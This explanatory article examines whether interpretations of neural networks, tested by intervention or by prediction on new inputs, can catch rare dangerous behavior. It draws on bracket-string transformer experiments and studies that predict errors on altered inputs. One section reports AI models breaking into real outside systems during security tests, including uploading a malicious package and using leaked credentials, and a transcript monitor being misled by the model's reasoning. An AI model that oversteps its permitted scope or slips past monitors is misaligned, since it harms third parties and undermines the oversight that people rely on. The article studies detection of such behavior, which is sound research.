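# Can interpretations that predict behavior on new inputs catch rare dangerous behaviors?

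## Two ways to test an interpretation, and what makes rare behavior hard to find

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks produce their outputs. An interpretation is a claim about how or why a model behaves a certain way, based at least partly on the model's internals or its own explanations of itself. Researchers can check an interpretation in two ways. They can change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the interpretation implies, or they can see whether the interpretation predicts the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to form it. An interpretation can pass one check and fail the other, so the choice of check matters, especially for models that behave well almost everywhere but do something dangerous in a few unusual contexts that ordinary testing is likely to miss. Researchers don't yet know which check better identifies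 the interpretations that help find such behavior.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine and must retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.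 An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after their assigned targets became unreachable.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old test records, without using interpretability. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents in six runs. The two victims it had contacted by then had noticed nothing.

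The fourth incident, from January, was in a batch of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organization, and then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The expanded search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

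### Looking inside, and changing what is there

Anthropic later examined the models' activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Attention heads are among the components that compute them, and they move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, usually the earlier ones. The larger the weight, the more information the head carries over from that position.

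Two tools made Mythos 5's activations readable. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Mythos 5 had explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real. Template lens scores for words of doubt such as "probably" were also a little higher in sentences that called the environment simulated, at 11.6% of token positions against 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the autoencoders can produce false descriptions and single-word scores are hard to interpret. Some descriptions also have a harmless explanation. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may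 just summarize the text the model was writing at that moment.

Readings of this kind suggest an interpretation without testing it. An *intervention test* judges an interpretation by whether it correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter the model's internals. The simplest alteration is ablation, which removes or flattens one component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of such a change on a single input as a difference:

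effect = (output score in the normal run) − (output score with the component's activations replaced)

The output score might be how strongly the model favors the correct answer. The replacement values can be zeros, the component's average activation, or activations from a run on another input. Another option for an attention head is to make it weight all the tokens it can attend to equally, which removes its attention pattern and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If a head lets a model match opening and closing brackets, as an interpretation might claim, making its attention uniform should damage the matching.

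Ablation shows whether a component matters, but little about what it computes. An interchange intervention is a stricter test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the interpretation is that it starts by adding the first two and stores that subtotal at a particular place in its activations. We run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and, separately, on 4 + 5 + 6. Then we repeat the first run, but replace the activation at that place with the one from the second run. If the place holds the subtotal, the network now has 9 instead of 3 and should answer 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the replacement made no difference, and any other answer would mean that the copied activation carried something besides the subtotal.

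Researchers do this for many pairs of inputs and report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the output matches what the interpretation implies. In a yes-or-no task, though, a worthless interpretation can match half the time by chance. Pairs in which the swap should change nothing are also too easy, because swapping at a place in the network that doesn't affect the output gives the same result. A high score on well-chosen pairs is still strong evidence that the network stores a quantity of the kind described and uses it, at least on inputs like those in the pairs.

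Such evidence may cover only part of a model's behavior. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, meaning a set of interacting components, typically explains 60–80% of behavioral variance. They add that components outside the circuit may still be important, for example in handling edge cases. Leaving those components out would be acceptable for most purposes, but it is a problem when looking for rare behaviors, because those are edge cases.

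### Forecasting outputs

The *prediction test* judges an interpretation by whether it correctly forecasts the model's outputs on inputs that nobody used to form it, without intervening on the model's internals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of prediction as a goal for interpretability research. They say researchers have mostly judged interpretations by whether they predict the effects of interventions. They are interested in the harder version of the test, where the new inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the in-distribution inputs on which the model was trained or studied.

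The break-ins are a rough example. In July Anthropic attributed them largely to the models' false belief that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. It based this interpretation mainly on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. If the interpretation was right about Mythos 5, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped the model. Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with such signs added. In reruns from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, it wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time with the added signs, up from 11% without them. The share of reruns in which it acted outside its sandbox hardly changed from about 45%. A line stating flatly that the host was live on the public internet did stop the upload by the original route, but even then the model looked for a simulated way to do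 the same thing in 22% of reruns.

The July interpretation's forecast was mostly wrong for Mythos 5 but more accurate for the internal research model. In the original run, that model had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. In reruns from the same point, it backed off only 5.5% of the time, and never when Anthropic swapped in a fictitious name. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that the situation was real, it backed off every time. All these edits belong with the prediction test because they changed the model's activations only by changing the text it read. Anthropic has since written that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

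Researchers score predictions in several ways. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. When a person or another model predicts behavior with the help of an explanation, researchers speak of simulatability, and the main measure is uplift, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. Detectors that give each input a suspicion score instead of a yes or no are usually measured by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful input scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

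The two tests reflect an old disagreement in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a good theory describes what is really there, so for them an interpretation should name the mechanism that the network actually uses. Instrumentalists ask only for correct predictions. Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists. They accept a pattern in a model's attention as an interpretation if it reveals which rule the model will follow, whether or not the pattern helps cause that behavior. They point out that geneticists usefully link red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlational studies, and that editing a single gene, supposedly the cleaner experiment, can disturb unrelated processes.

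A realist can fairly reply that a correlation that has held on every input so far may not hold on the untested input that triggers a rare behavior, while a complete account of the mechanism would cover all inputs. But hardly anyone has a complete account of a mechanism in a large model, and partial accounts generalize poorly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal interpretations often fail when the inputs shift. In one of its examples, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

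The same paper illustrates the source of the problem with a thought experiment. Imagine a translation model whose training text includes male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that activates for these people could be tracking either "doctor" or "male". On familiar inputs, both interpretations make the same predictions and imply the same interventions. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them, but someone has to think of writing it. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive, which amounts to asking for both tests.

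### What "catching" a behavior can mean

People who hope interpretability will catch dangerous behavior may have any of three tasks in mind, and a method that does one well can be useless for another.

One job is to flag a dangerous input or action as it arrives. This requires a score that quickly separates bad cases from good ones, but not an explanation of why the model misbehaves. Anthropic replayed the incidents through several monitors. Its newest live monitors, built to detect models leaving their test environments, caught the behavior reliably. A different monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions. That monitor was given the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and it rated the actions as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

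The company's classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents that it studied in depth. It leaves them off during security tests because those tests consist of attacks, so the classifiers flag too much. False alarms are a persistent problem in detecting dangerous behavior, and the problem gets worse as the behavior gets rarer, because even a small error rate on the harmless cases can produce false alarms that far outnumber the real cases.

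Another job is to find the behavior, or the trigger that switches it on, before release. Anthropic's methods failed to do this, and the company says its pre-release auditing gave no warning that misalignment of this severity was present. It had never run a security exercise that had no intended solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now has one, which should help in these particular circumstances, though the company thinks other gaps probably remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the first disclosure and the full assessment, treats misalignment that depends on context separately from misalignment that pervades a model. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

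An interpretation could help a lot with this second job. A tester who knows what a model responds to has some idea which inputs to try and doesn't have to come across the right one by chance. Lee and colleagues describe studying the model's internals on ordinary inputs, working out where it is likely to go wrong, and building a set of hard test cases from that. The tester succeeds by producing an input on which the model demonstrably misbehaves, and an interpretation can lead a tester to one even if it gets many other things about the model wrong.

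The remaining task is to estimate how often the behavior will occur. That rate is how often the dangerous circumstances arise multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when they do. For the break-ins, these two frequencies are very different. The first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, with a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

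Neither number measures how often this behavior would occur after release. The first comes from one company's test records and pools several models, and four of the six runs were repeats of a single exercise. Anthropic says the second is probably too high because the automated auditor running the simulation was trying to draw out bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions come up in real use. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a third figure, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs there, with internet access deliberately switched on.

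Doing one of these jobs well does little to accomplish the others. A detector may recognize the state a model is in when it misbehaves without indicating which inputs lead to that state. Someone who knows the exact trigger for a behavior can't tell from that alone how often users will produce it by accident.

### Why a good average can hide a rare case

Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 input in 100,000, and someone interprets it as always harmless. This interpretation's predictions are 99.999% accurate, but they miss every dangerous case. Testing it on 1,000 random inputs would probably not expose the error, because the chance of including even one dangerous case is only about 1% (1 − 0.99999^1,000). A 95% chance would take roughly 300,000 inputs. A service that handles ten million such inputs a day would produce about a hundred dangerous outputs in that time.

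Average accuracy can also rank interpretations in the wrong order. Suppose one interpretation is right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs but wrong on every dangerous one, while another is right on 99.8% of ordinary inputs and on every dangerous one. Over a very large random sample, the first scores 99.90% and the second 99.80%, because dangerous inputs are so rare that getting all of them right instead of wrong raises the score by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the first, although only the second helps catch the dangerous behavior.

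AUROC avoids part of this because it compares pairs of harmful and harmless cases, regardless of how common each kind is. The "always harmless" forecaster gives every input the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. But computing an AUROC requires harmful cases, and there are none in the situation that matters most, before anyone has seen the behavior. Researchers get around this by deliberately planting a behavior in a model and measuring how well a detector finds that planted behavior.

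Intervention tests have the same weakness, but it is easier to overlook because the procedure feels more like dissection than sampling. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over pairs of inputs. If a dangerous behavior appears on one input in 100,000, a thousand random pairs have about a 2% chance of including a case of it. If that case produced a mismatch, the score would drop by only 0.1 percentage points, which most people would dismiss as noise. Ablation effects are also averaged. In the framework of Barez and colleagues, a behavior is defined by a set of prompts, and a component's importance is its mean effect over that set. Researchers who want the circuit for a whole task combine scores across inputs to remove noise specific to single examples, and a behavior this rare looks just like that noise.

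Interchange interventions also have a gap that more pairs would not close, because they test only the quantities that the interpretation names. If the network contains a small mechanism that checks for a trigger, and the interpretation omits it, nobody designs a swap to test it. The adding network above could store its subtotals exactly where the interpretation puts them, pass every swap, and still give an absurd answer whenever the third number is 7,341.

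Both tests can do better than their averages if researchers choose the cases instead of drawing them at random. For the prediction test, they can pick inputs on which rival interpretations disagree, like the sentence about the female doctor, or inputs on which an interpretation predicts alarming behavior. One alarming prediction that comes true is more useful than thousands of correct predictions of harmless behavior. Such a prediction has to come from a specific interpretation, not a summary such as "the model is generally careful".

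Researchers can intervene on a network by setting its activations directly, to put it into states that ordinary text seldom or never produces. This might set off a hidden behavior even if they don't know its trigger. But a network in an artificial state may misbehave in ways that no input could cause, so researchers would still have to find an input that causes the behavior before calling it a danger.

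## Small transformers on bracket strings: predictions that hold where ablation disagrees

Li and colleagues tested their proposal on small networks in experiments they first posted in July 2025 and have since revised. They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read a string of brackets and answer True or False. The networks had one, two or three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while language models usually have billions. Bracket strings suit such work because researchers control exactly how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) lists unfamiliar lengths and deeper nesting among the options. Li and colleagues chose a difference that would make two rules give different answers.

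### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Under the equal-count rule, a string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening bracket. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far, reading from left to right, minus the number of closing brackets. A properly nested string never goes below depth zero and ends at zero.

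The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule labels it True. Its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The third bracket has nothing to close, so the nesting rule labels the string False.

Half of the 200,000 training strings were properly nested, and so True under both rules, and the other half had unequal counts, and so False under both. The researchers left out strings like "())(", which have equal counts but aren't properly nested, and used them as the new inputs. Such strings make up about 16% of all possible strings of 20 brackets.

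All the models scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, but their answers on the new strings varied widely. The nesting rule makes every new string False, so the share of False answers measures how closely a model follows that rule. A score of 100% matches the nesting rule perfectly, and 0% matches the equal-count rule perfectly. Sixty-six models answered True every time. Twenty-eight answered False at least 90% of the time, but only three of them always did. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could move a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

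### Forecasting the rule from attention

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention on ordinary strings. The models give their answer at an end-of-string marker, so the researchers recorded how much weight each head gave each bracket from that marker. In some heads, the weights tracked depth. A *violation-detecting* head gives more weight to brackets at negative depth, such as the third one in "())(". A *sign-matching* head does this only when the string's last bracket is at negative depth, and otherwise gives more weight to brackets at zero or above. Either kind counts as a *hierarchical head* if it shows its pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contain both brackets at negative depth and brackets at zero or above.

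The forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on ordinary strings will follow the nesting rule on new ones. A model counted as following the rule if it answered False on more than half of the new strings, which is a lenient threshold. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule (precision 0.96), and 68% of those that followed the rule had a hierarchical head (recall 0.68).

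The models that the forecast missed may have nested by other means. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen et al., 2023) shows that a transformer can balance brackets while spreading its attention evenly. It also shows that ordinary training produces very different solutions to the same bracket task, and it warns against drawing conclusions from single heads. So although finding a hierarchical head is good evidence that a model will nest, failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it won't.

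The researchers had studied the pattern in the same models those figures describe, so they also ran a held-out test. They fitted predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and ranked the other 120 by how likely they were to nest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The head rule reached an AUROC of 0.85. A predictor that used only the models' hyperparameters, and none of their internals, did better, at 0.95. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, here the number of layers, the width, and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

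The ranking reversed when the predictors were tested on new combinations of depth and weight decay. Li and colleagues held out all 30 models that shared one combination, fitted the predictors on the rest, and did this for each of the six combinations that contained both nesting and non-nesting models. The hyperparameters' AUROC fell to 0.54, about chance, while the head rule still had an AUROC of 0.73. Much of that fall comes from the test's design, since models in a held-out group differ only in width, which had no significant effect on which rule a model learned. But this test is also more realistic, because a developer usually has one large model, trained in a new way, and no statistics on other models trained that way.

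The interpretation contributes less to these scores than it appears to. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on five generic summaries of the attention weights that don't refer to depth, such as the size of the largest weight and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string. The classifier scored 0.88 in the random splits and 0.75 on unseen settings, slightly above the head rule both times. The attention weights clearly contain a signal that a forecaster can use without understanding it as depth tracking. However, the classifier had to be trained on models whose answers on the new strings the researchers already knew. Someone could have proposed the head rule without seeing those answers, because it comes from an idea of what nesting requires.

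### What ablation did

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make a model follow the rule less often. The researchers made attention uniform in every head at once and reran the new strings. The share of False answers fell, as expected, in models with violation-detecting heads, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. The models with sign-matching heads therefore followed the nesting rule more often without their attention patterns, even though these heads were about as strongly associated with nesting as violation-detecting heads were.

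Flattening every head at once can't show which head is responsible, because a sign-matching head may tend to occur alongside another head that matters more. Li and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and, in another version, replaced each attention pattern with its average. The results went in the same directions, with smaller effects for single heads.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests how it could interfere with detecting bad nesting. A string with equal counts of open and close brackets ends at depth zero, so on every new string such a head gives more weight to the brackets that are in order than to the ones that prove the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads are by-products of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are useless leftovers from early training, because weight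 decay tends to remove such leftovers and sign-matching heads are more common in models trained with it.

The forecast relied on heads that the researchers had identified from ordinary strings, but the reversal appears in heads identified from their behavior on new strings. Ablating the heads identified from ordinary strings tended to reduce nesting for both types, so ablation and forecast mostly agree for the heads an investigator could have found in advance. The reversal still shows that an attention pattern can accompany a behavior while working against it, but someone with only ordinary data would not have found the reversal.

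The effect of ablation on ordinary strings matters more for finding rare behavior. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average, and the changes in accuracy on ordinary and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Someone who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter in these models. Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones, so they treat a null result from ablation on ordinary data as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. In a safety investigation, a component could matter in a rare dangerous case even if removing it changes nothing on a thousand everyday prompts.

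This criticism applies more to the inputs researchers choose for interventions than to intervention itself. The same ablation was informative once the team ran it on the new strings, and other experiments have found that mechanisms confirmed by intervention predict errors on changed inputs well.

### English questions, and larger models

The reversal did not recur in a second setting. Li and colleagues analyzed 79 small language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and every training sentence was compatible with both rules. The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving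 the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

This time the predictor was a head in the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had a head that did this on ordinary sentences. Its presence predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, which implies that about 53 of the models, or 67%, followed the rule. The rate was 76% among models with the head and about 40% among those without it. The head is a modest signal, since predicting the rule for every model would already be right about two-thirds of the time. It is a cleaner signal than the one in the bracket experiment because all 79 models had the same hyperparameters and differed essentially only in their random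 seeds.

Ablating these heads had an average effect of less than one percentage point on new sentences, whichever ablation method the researchers used, and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The heads may not contribute to the behavior, or other parts of the network may do the same job when the heads are removed. Li and colleagues write that the reversal they saw with brackets is "not a general result but a proof of existence".

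Work on larger models supports a weaker version of the idea. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% on sums written in numerals, but much lower on the same sums in words (36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian). In each model, the researchers used a fast approximation to intervening on each unit to estimate how much it contributes to the answer, and took the top 1% of units for numeral sums as the numeric circuit. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit tended to solve more English sums (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models).

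The same held for individual sums. The model almost always got a worded sum wrong when it barely engaged the numeric circuit. A right answer was more likely when the sum did engage the circuit, but still uncertain, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success. However, entropy, which ignores the internals and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did as well or better. In a comparison on one of the models, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variance in correctness in English, and the circuit measure accounted for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%.

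The circuit measure also requires observing the model as it processes the worded sums, whereas Li and colleagues needed only ordinary inputs. It predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what the model will do if it's wrong. The same is true of the circuit comparison that Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* to rank 48 image classifiers by accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

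### Eighteen models with a third rule

On new strings, eighteen of the bracket models answered True if the first bracket was an opening one and False if it was a closing one. This was neither of the two rules that the experiment was built to compare.

| String | Kind | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | ordinary | True | True | True |
| ((() | ordinary | False | False | True |
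|)( | new | True | False | True |
| )()( | new | True | False | False |

These models answered False on about 55% of the new strings because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. The share is above half because the researchers had removed the properly nested strings, all of which begin with an opening bracket.

The first-symbol rule can't explain how these models handled ordinary strings. It gets every True string right but only about half of the False ones, for an accuracy of around 75%, while the models scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues infer that other subroutines handle the ordinary strings and that the first-symbol check dominates on the new ones. A model would behave this way if it answered True only when the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. The count is enough to classify every ordinary string, so checking the first bracket as well changes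 nothing there. The new strings always have equal counts, so the model's answer would depend only on the first bracket.

All 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay, and they made up 60% of that group. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up following the equal-count rule. Most one-layer models appear to go through a first-symbol phase early in training. Li and colleagues call the circuit behind this phase *vestigial*, meaning that the model used it early on and no longer needs it. Weight decay seems to remove this circuit. Without weight decay, the circuit can stay in the network and have no noticeable effect until the model receives an unfamiliar input.

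Leftovers of this kind have misled interpretability researchers before. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how neurons that activate for only one class of output seemed a promising way to interpret a network, until researchers found that these neurons harm its performance. Researchers later traced them to an early stage of training.

The first-symbol rule is the closest thing in these experiments to a hidden behavior. Nobody planted it, scores on ordinary strings don't reveal it, and it determines the output on a well-defined class of inputs. The analogy is loose, though, because the behavior is harmless and a tester who tried a handful of equal-count strings would have seen it at once. A dangerous behavior with a narrow trigger would be far harder to find by chance.

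The head-based forecast could not have revealed it, because that forecast only covers whether a model will nest. Hierarchical heads typically occur in models with two or three layers, so the forecast for a one-layer model would normally be that it won't nest. That is correct, but someone who had listed only the two original rules would then assume that the model follows the equal-count rule and answers True on every new string. For these 18 models, that assumption would be wrong 55% of the time. The scoring could even have hidden the mistake. If Li and colleagues had extended their cutoff for precision and recall to one-layer models, the 18 would have counted as nesting models, because they answered False on slightly more than half of the new strings.

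The researchers discovered the rule from the models' behavior on the new strings. They grouped the models by their answers, and the 18 formed their own cluster, with nearly identical judgments on individual strings. This works well when researchers already have the inputs that reveal a behavior, but someone looking for a rare behavior lacks them.

Intervening on the network would not have removed the difficulty. If the 18 models used the combination described above, deleting the first-symbol check would change no answers on ordinary strings. An interchange intervention could reveal the check. It would run the model on a properly nested string but replace the internal value that records the first bracket with the value from a string that starts with a closing bracket. The answer should flip from True to False, but only someone who already suspected that the first bracket mattered would try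 this swap.

### Where a list of candidates could come from

Both tests therefore depend on someone having thought of the right rule. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts, which is good advice once the shortcuts are known. For bracket strings, a researcher could list most of the simple possibilities in an afternoon, such as the first symbol, the last symbol, the length, and the longest run of one bracket. A language model might respond to far too many features of ordinary text for anyone to list them this way.

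Lee and colleagues hope that researchers can find the candidates by examining a model's internals. In their example, this might reveal that a translation model has entangled features for profession and gender. They concede that current methods still struggle to detect spurious correlations, features that accompany the right answer in training but aren't the reason for it. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable features, have shown some promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on out-of-distribution data.

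At least once, researchers have used a language model's internals to find an unexpected input that disrupts its behavior. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a large model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Certain attention heads help it count the characters since the last line break by attending back to that break. When the researchers examined these heads on a wider range of text, they found that the heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In records of code changes, "@@" is a delimiter, so it can be a sensible place to start a count. The researchers predicted that it would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. They tested this on a passage where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. When they inserted "@@" without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the insertion disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character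 strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that were highly disruptive mostly resembled code or delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to be more disruptive.

The researchers didn't have to guess "@@" in advance, and the prediction they drew from it held on text unlike the text where they found it. But they found it by watching the heads on a broad sample of text that already contained "@@". Researchers couldn't have found the bracket models' behavior this way, because the first bracket never decided the answer in the ordinary strings. The method could likewise miss a trigger that is absent from all the text researchers examine.

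## Mechanisms confirmed by intervention as predictors of errors on changed inputs

A language model that does a task well can start making mistakes when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the currency sign in a question about prices. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these mistakes using mechanisms that interventions had already confirmed on ordinary prompts. The approach mostly worked, especially on tasks whose mechanism researchers already understood well. The bracket experiments had given some reason to doubt that it would, since ablation on ordinary strings had revealed little about behavior on new ones.

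### Where the model stores a variable

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. One task asks whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $5 and $9, and then gives the item's price. According to earlier research, a language model solves this task by checking whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and it answers yes only if both are true.

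To find where Llama stores the result of each check, the team used *distributed alignment search*. In the adding network described earlier, an interchange intervention could simply copy the whole activation at one place. A language model packs many pieces of information into each activation, so copying all of it would carry over too much. Distributed alignment search looks for a set of directions within the activation that hold only the variable of interest. It then swaps the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

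new activation = (base activation without its part along the directions) + (source activation's part along the directions)

The base run receives the value that the source run supplies. The search adjusts the directions until the model's answers after the swap match those the described mechanism would produce. It trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the price task, the search located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

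### From a stored variable to a predicted error

*Counterfactual simulation* uses these locations to judge an answer to an altered prompt. Suppose the prompt is full of typos ("Does the item cost b/t $5 && $9?!!"), the item costs $7, and the model answers yes. If the usual mechanism produced that answer, both checks came out true. The method tests for this as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt that fails only the lower-bound check and that the model answers correctly, such as one with the same bounds and an item at $3. The answer is no.
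2. Repeat that run, but replace the lower-bound check with its value from the typo prompt. Both checks should now be true, so the answer should change to yes.
3. Do the same for the upper-bound check, starting from an item at $12.
4. Repeat all this with other ordinary prompts. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the score, and a low score predicts that the answer to the typo prompt is wrong.

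Using many ordinary prompts matters because the rest of the activation also affects the output. If Y is the answer, V the stored variable and B everything else in the activation, the score estimates

P(Y | V) = the average of P(Y | V, B) over many values of B

A cleanly computed variable should lead to the same answer whatever the background. If the typos have garbled it, some swaps will fail.

The method needs no examples of the model making mistakes, which helps when mistakes are rare. However, it tests whether the usual mechanism produced an answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the answer is right. In its simplest version, the expected output is the model's own answer to the altered prompt. If typos caused the model to store a clean "true" for an item below the lower bound, every swap could go as expected and the wrong answer would get a high score.

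*Value probing* is an alternative that needs less computation because it avoids the repeated runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on ordinary prompts to read the variable's value from the located directions. They then apply it to the altered prompt and use the probability of the more likely value as the score. If the classifier assigns a 99% probability to the lower-bound check being true, the method predicts a correct answer. If the probability is only 60%, the activation lies near the boundary between true and false, and an error is more likely. Like the repeated-run method, value probing cannot detect a wrong value that the model has stored cleanly.

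### Ten altered settings

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, altering each in two ways. They chose alterations that keep the task the same but lower the model's accuracy.

| Task | What the model has to do | Alterations, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency sign (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
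| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once in a passage | Chinese names (98% → 83%); reworded prompt (98% → 71%) |
| RAVEL | Give the country of a city | Prompt in Japanese (90% → 86%); example cities all from one country (90% → 78%) |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labeled Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% → 60%); an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" (65% → 55%) |
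| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage is from | Longer passages (97% → 96%); reworded prompt (97% → 92%) |

The comparison methods were confidence scores and linear probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model gives its own output. Linear probes are classifiers that predict a property by projecting the model's activations onto one direction. Huang and colleagues trained them to separate right answers from wrong ones, usually at the last token of the prompt.

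Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. The exceptions were the relabeled exam options and the longer Harry Potter passages. On the latter, the model's confidence in its answer tokens did better, with an AUROC of 0.931. Counterfactual simulation's average AUROC was 13.84% above the earlier baselines. This appears to be a difference in AUROC points, since it averaged about 0.86 and the best single baseline, a confidence score, averaged about 0.72. The advantage would shrink to about six points if the best baseline were used for each setting, but which baseline is best varies too much to predict reliably.

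The contrast is greatest for indirect object identification. On ordinary prompts, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.999 and the probe on the last token had 0.822. When the names were Chinese, counterfactual simulation still scored 0.997, but the probe fell to 0.607 and value probing scored only 0.611. On reworded prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.444, which means it ranked wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than not. In this case, therefore, the method had to test what the model does with the right variable as well as know where the model stores it.

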